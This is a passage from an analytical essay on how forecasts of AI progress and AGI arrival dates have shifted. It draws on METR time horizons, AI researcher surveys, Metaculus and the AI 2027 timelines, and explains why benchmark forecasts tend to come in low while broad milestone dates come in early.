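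People who follow AI closely also underestimated its progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author's January prediction for METR's 50% horizon that year already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, but anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well.

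AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at 65 percent, and later about 75 percent, of their scenario's pace.

### Applying Musk's test to groups

Since 2020, large groups of forecasters have moved their predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier. Sarma and colleagues compare the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Between the two surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026.

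The survey's forecast date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which by Musk's test would mean that AI had accelerated enormously. But METR's time horizon was still growing at its old rate or hardly at all then, and Epoch AI's index probably hadn't sped up yet. What had changed was that the public could now use ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were evidently better than many researchers had expected.

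Some forecast dates moved later even when AI ability was improving faster. Sarma and colleagues put the Metaculus forecasts of general AI at about five years away in 2025, or roughly 2030. The April 2026 median was two years later than that, though both figures are rounded, so the true shift may be smaller. In 2025, the AI Futures Project also moved its dates later, while METR's horizon was growing much faster than its long-run trend. Forecasters can move a date later despite rapid progress if they had expected even faster progress.

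*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a group's median can also move because different people are forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute can avoid this problem by surveying many of the same people repeatedly. The same 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, in 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most of them changed their minds only slightly.

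The sharpest recent change in forecasts came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, and he expected faster progress than any of his colleagues. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

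This is the best example yet of what Musk described, since the forecasters moved their dates in response to a measured speed-up. But much of the evidence was not new. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 a little below 50 percent. He thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, the dates moved suddenly in November because forecasters had been slow to react, and AI changed less suddenly than the jump suggests.

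### One acronym, many milestones

Forecasters' dates now range over almost ninety years, largely because they are predicting different things.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, April 2026 | 2032 |
| Machines outperform people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
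| AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The third and fifth rows come from the same survey. Once machines can do every task better than people, nothing technical should prevent them from doing every job, yet the researchers put the two milestones 69 years apart. Some of the gap is reasonable, because companies need time to adopt new technology and people may prefer human teachers or judges. But these reasons seem unlikely to explain a gap that long, and the wording of the questions probably accounts for some of it. Sarma and colleagues note that wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

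The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the Institute's median expert gave an 80 percent chance. On that assumption, the experts' median estimates were a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Without it, combining the medians gives an even chance of AGI by around 2057. This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.

The question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. In the 2022 tournament's version, AGI would count as having arrived by 2030 if the philosopher Nick Bostrom said it had. Experts gave that a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent.

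Questions about how a panel will later describe progress make it possible to settle a vague forecast, but they can confuse people who read the results. In an early question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid as the best description of progress. A panelist certain that progress will be slow might still answer 20 percent for rapid because they expect a fifth of the panel to choose it, so the answer doesn't mean they see a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the Institute revised its report and announcement after critics raised the problem.

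Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity, and were rewarded for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group changed the other's views much.

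Past accuracy doesn't settle the argument either, because the tournament's organisers found almost no correlation between how accurately people forecast the first 38 questions and how worried they were about the long term.

### Why scores came early and milestones late

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, while dates for broad milestones such as self-driving or AGI have often been too early. Much of this contrast comes from which forecasts can be checked. A benchmark forecast is for a set day, when the score can turn out higher or lower than predicted. Until AGI arrives, the only AGI dates that can be proven wrong are those that were too early, however good forecasters are overall. A forecast of AGI by 2025 has failed, for example, but a forecast of 2050 can't yet be shown to be too late. If AGI arrived next year, thousands of researchers' forecasts would prove too late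 at once.

The choice of benchmarks has the opposite effect. Forecasters usually ask about a test while it is new and models do badly on it, and a score of 7 percent can rise much further than it can fall. Developers also tend to work on tests that the field is watching, particularly if a computer can mark the answers. Progress on the image test was slower than Steinhardt's forecasters expected, but that test measured robustness, which probably attracted less effort than mathematics or language.

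A broad milestone requires a system to do everything on a long list, so the date it is reached depends on the hardest item. A car that handles 99 percent of situations is impressive in a demonstration but still needs a driver. People who extrapolate from early successes, as Musk seems to have done in 2013, can get the date wrong even if they correctly predict how quickly the easy part will improve.

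The same problem may now affect forecasts of automated research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could do at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 were predicting when AI would replace researchers, and Naam's data are more relevant to that than a benchmark score.
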